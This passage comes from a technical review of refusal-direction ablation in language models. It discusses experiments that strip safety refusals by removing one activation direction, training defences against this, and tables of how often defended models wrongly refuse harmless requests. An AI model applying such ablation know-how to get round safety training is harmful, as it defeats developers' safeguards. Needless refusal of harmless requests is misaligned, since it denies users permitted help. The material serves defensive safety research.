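- the same reasoning, with every sentence that judges the request or plans a refusal replaced by a neutral sentence of similar length
- the same reasoning, with the same number of other sentences replaced

The model would have to answer immediately after each passage so that it could not write the judgement again. If it refused 95 requests after the unchanged reasoning, 20 after the second passage and 93 after the third, most of the refusals would depend on the written judgement. If it still refused 90 after the second passage, it would not need the written judgement to refuse most of the requests.

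A reverse test would take requests that the ablated model now answers and insert the reasoning that the unedited model wrote before refusing them. If the model then refused with r̂ still ablated, the inserted reasoning would have to be acting through other components of the activations. The experimenter could look for those components by comparing the activations with and without the inserted reasoning, then check whether they were already active before the ablation.

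## Whether training can make more refusal survive

Most of the experiments so far tested models with their existing safety training. Researchers have also changed the training to see whether more refusal survives ablation. If two training methods teach a model to refuse the same requests, but much more refusal survives ablation after one method than after the other, the model's dependence on a single direction must come partly from how it was trained.

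Training could help refusal survive in at least three ways. It could spread refusal over more directions, teach the model to rebuild refusal by another route, or make the direction harder to estimate. Suppose a model refuses when its total refusal signal is above 3:

| Effect of training | Signal before ablation | Effect of ablation | Signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal is spread out | 2 along each of three directions | Removes one of the three | 4 |
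| Refusal is rebuilt | 6 along one direction | Removes it, but later layers or tokens add 4 along another | 4 |
| The direction is harder to estimate | 6 along one direction | Removes an estimate that is 55 degrees off | 4 |

The model refuses in all three cases, so an experimenter would again have to check whether other directions were active before the ablation or only afterwards. If the estimate of the refusal direction was bad, other directions would make no difference.

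### Training with the direction removed

The most direct approach is to remove the refusal direction while the model is learning to refuse. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, did this with three models that are now old. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. About half the time, they removed the direction from the activations on the harmful requests, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. They re-estimated the direction every four training steps, because training could move it.

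The researchers tested each model by setting the component of its activations along the refusal direction to its average on harmless requests. The table shows the share of replies that were harmful under this ablation, averaged over three judges (HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 2 and a StrongREJECT classifier).

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
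| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training on the same examples, without the ablation, is a good control. In Llama-3, nearly all the improvement came from removing the refusal direction during training. This is strong evidence that a model's dependence on one direction comes partly from its training. In Gemma, however, about two thirds of the improvement came from the extra refusal examples alone.

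The model may have learned a shortcut. Training removed the direction only on harmful requests, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever the component was missing. The test makes this less likely because it set the component to a value typical of harmless requests instead of zero.

The ablated Llama-3 model sometimes opened in a friendly tone and then declined. In one case, it answered a request about identity theft with a joke before saying that it couldn't help. Ablation apparently still affected the first words. This pattern is consistent with the model rebuilding refusal as it wrote, but the examples are hand-picked, and Yu and colleagues did not examine the trained models' activations.

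In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the SORRY-Bench group) developed a similar method, which they describe as forcing the model to rebuild refusal. They estimated one direction before training, then removed it at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. In their main setting, they chose each layer with probability 0.5 and each token within that layer with probability 0.5, so they ablated about a quarter of the activations. They did this on harmless examples too, so the model could not simply learn to refuse whenever the direction was missing. They also trained the models to refuse when a reply had already begun with harmful text.

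They then ablated two directions in each trained model, one estimated from that model and one from the original model. The table shows how often ablation led to a harmful answer. The paper does not name the judge that decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Random ablation, trained model's direction | Random ablation, original model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
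| Llama-3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

In Llama-2, ablating the original direction had no effect, but ablating one estimated from the trained model still worked on more than a third of requests. Some of the apparent protection was therefore only a change in where the direction pointed. In Llama-3 and Gemma, neither ablation worked, so a simple change of direction can't explain those results.

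Xie and colleagues also tried three other ways of estimating a direction in the trained Llama-3 model, two based on work by Wollschläger and colleagues. None succeeded on more than 1.3% of requests. A bad estimate is therefore less likely to explain the low success rate. But the team did not compare activations with and without ablation, so the results don't show that the model rebuilds refusal.

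One result from Xie and colleagues seems to conflict with the earlier study. When they recomputed the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had done, ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of requests in Llama-3. This version also failed 76.2% of the time when a reply began with harmful text, although training on such replies without any ablation had reduced that figure to 3.0%. Something probably went wrong in the training itself. Xie and colleagues say the recomputed directions were very unstable, so the result is weak evidence against the original method.

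### Training on different text

Models may depend on one direction for refusal partly because their refusals are so short and similar. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tested this by training three models to give longer refusals. They used GPT-4o to write replies to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each reply contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They mixed these examples with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers.

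After training, the researchers estimated new refusal directions from each model and ablated the one whose removal reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of replies coherent. They used Qwen2.5-14B to judge the replies to 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusal after ablation, original | Refusal after ablation, longer refusals | Coherent replies after ablation, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
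| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so both nonsense and a neutral overview with no refusal after it could count as refusal. Nonsense can't explain the result, because even in Llama-2 at least 81.8% of replies must have been both coherent and safe. But some of the safe replies may have been deflections, which the researchers did not count separately.

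They also did not train a comparison model on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the improvement may come from additional refusal training. However, the controls in the two studies of training with ablation suggest that such training usually has a much smaller effect.

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. As evidence, they report that ablation reduced the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts by less in models trained on longer refusals than in the original models. For Llama-2, the distance fell from 112.0 to 83.3 in the original and from 74.6 to 61.0 in the trained version.

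This evidence seems weak. After ablation, the original Llama-2 still separated the two groups by more than the trained version had before ablation, yet it refused far less. The distance between two averages also can't show how many dimensions refusal occupies, because any two points differ along a single line.

The timing of the refusal might explain the result instead. Experimenters usually estimate the direction at the end of the prompt, when a model trained on these longer replies is about to write a neutral overview and won't explicitly refuse until several sentences later. The estimated direction may therefore capture less of what produces the refusal. If so, the training made the direction harder to estimate or moved the decision to a later token, and neither would require the model to represent refusal in more dimensions.

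Developers can also include safety data in pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* tested 1.7-billion-parameter models whose developers had used different combinations of four methods: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tagging harmful content, and adding examples of refusals. The version with only filtered and rewritten text refused harmful requests most often before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding either tags or refusal examples reduced the loss.

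The paper concludes that a combination of safety data spreads safety cues through the model, but it did not measure this. The edit is also flawed, because the procedure as described subtracts each group's own average before looking for the direction of greatest variation. This removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which the usual method relies on. The edit did reduce refusal in several models, so the direction must have had some connection with refusal. But the most robust version may have been the one whose refusal direction was estimated least accurately.

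### Whether refusal occupies more dimensions

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues directly examined how training changes the number of dimensions involved in refusal. They studied latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to push it towards bad outputs, so that it learns to behave well anyway. They had expected this to spread refusal over more dimensions.

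They compared the original Llama-2 7B with two other versions, one trained with disturbances to the input token vectors and the other with disturbances to the residual stream at layer 4. To see how each version represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, they paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then split these differences into perpendicular components, ordered by size. If all the differences lay along one line, the largest component would account for 100% of the variation.

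| Version of Llama-2 7B | Refusal after ablating its own direction | Largest component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Disturbed at the input | 38.1% | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Disturbed at layer 4 | 16.9% | 54% | 20% |

The version disturbed at layer 4 gained a much larger second component, but its two largest components together accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original. Training had reorganised the difference between harmful and harmless requests and concentrated it in fewer components. The model was no better at refusing after its own refusal direction was ablated. It may have been slightly worse, but the gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is within the margin of error for 520 requests.

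Dividing 1 by the largest component's share gives a rough estimate of the stable rank, the measure Labunets used. The estimate is 2.0 for the original, 2.3 for the version disturbed at the input and 1.9 for the version disturbed at layer 4. The version with the highest stable rank kept the most refusal, which fits Labunets's finding and the several-directions view. But the differences are small, and three versions of one old model are very little evidence. The components also reflect differences in subject between the paired requests, and the researchers did not test whether ablating the second component affected refusal.

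Another of their results favours the one-direction view. When they ablated a direction taken from the version disturbed at layer 4, the original Llama-2 refused only 10.8% of requests, about half as many as when they ablated its own direction. Much of the refusal that remained after they ablated its own direction may therefore have been due to a poor estimate of that direction.

Only one of the five studies, by Abbas and colleagues, measured how many dimensions the relevant activations occupied. Xie and colleagues gave the best evidence on whether the refusal direction was merely harder to estimate, because they tried several estimates. None of the five measured whether a new refusal signal appeared after ablation, so the idea that training teaches models to rebuild refusal remains untested.

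### Making the direction harder to estimate

Some newer defences try to make the estimate of the refusal direction wrong. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes, then adjusts later parts of the network to respond to the substitutes as they did to the originals. The refusal score after ablation rose by 2.2 points in Llama-3 8B and 14.7 points in Gemma-2 9B. But Gemma's rate of harmful output stayed close to that of the undefended model, so the extra refusals may mostly have replaced replies that were already harmless. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) instead adds a misleading signal to a finished model, so that an experimenter removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place.

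Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that most earlier training methods leave harmful and harmless requests easy to separate, so a usable direction can still be found. Their method reduces the separation itself, while training the model to keep its original refusals and helpful answers. They measure separation along the estimated direction as

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

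If harmful requests average 6 along the direction, harmless ones average 0 and each group has a variance of 2, then d is 36/4 = 9. If training moves the averages to 1 apart and the variances stay the same, d falls to 1/4 = 0.25.

A model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when their average activations are the same. Suppose harmless requests sit at 0 along some direction, while half the harmful ones sit at 3 and the other half at −3. Both groups average 0, so the difference in means is zero, but the network could still refuse whenever the activation is far from 0 on either side. Refusal could therefore survive without using more dimensions.

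Brugere and colleagues compared their method with six earlier defences, including the one by Yu and colleagues, on eight models. Their method had the best average on a score that combined safety with the quality of the replies, but they were testing their own defence, so the result needs independent confirmation. According to Young's review, later tests have found some training defences much weaker than first reported, though it is unclear whether these include any of the five studied here.

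### The cost in refused harmless requests

Training a model to refuse without its usual signal for harm could make it refuse harmless requests too. To measure this, Xie and colleagues varied the probability of selecting layers and tokens for ablation while training Llama-3 8B, then tested the resulting models on 200 harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

| Probability used in training | Ablation succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
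|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the protection appeared as the probability rose from 0.3 to 0.5, which also increased refusals of harmless requests by 5 percentage points. Raising the probability further added at most 3.3 points of protection and increased those refusals by another 12 to 21 points. The paper's main results give 0.2% instead of 3.3% for the 0.5 setting, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

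The effect of training on refusals of harmless requests also depends on the model. Compared with ordinary refusal training, random ablation reduced these refusals from 51.0% to 21.5% in Llama-2 and from 33.0% to 8.5% in Mistral, but increased them from 20.0% to 30.5% in Gemma. Yu and colleagues found little increase. Their trained Llama-3 answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 97.2% for the original. Their trained Mistral answered 88.4%, down from 92.4%, but ordinary refusal training caused the same fall.

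Both groups trained on some requests from the same benchmarks. They kept these separate from the test requests, but their models may still refuse other kinds of harmless requests more often. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test refusals of harmless requests. Another drawback of their method is that it makes every refusal longer.

### What the remaining behaviour protects against

A disclaimer gives almost no protection against someone who intends to cause harm. If a model writes a complete forged medical note beneath a warning about fraud, the user can delete the warning and use the note. A disclaimer may help someone who didn't know that forgery was illegal, or who would be at risk if they followed bad advice. None of the five training studies measured how disclaimers affected what people did.

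A vague answer or a deflection protects more, because the user doesn't get the requested content from that reply. But how much it protects depends on why the model was vague. If the model lacks the knowledge, a more capable one with the same remaining safety behaviour might give a full answer. If it has the knowledge but usually withholds it, another attempt might succeed. If a model withholds the answer 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one full answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may refuse some requests every time, so a 90% refusal rate could mean anything from complete protection on most requests to weak protection on all of them.

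A model that answers every question vaguely would produce little harmful content but would also be of little use. Brugere and colleagues therefore measured not only harm but also coherence, directness and how often the model refused harmless requests.
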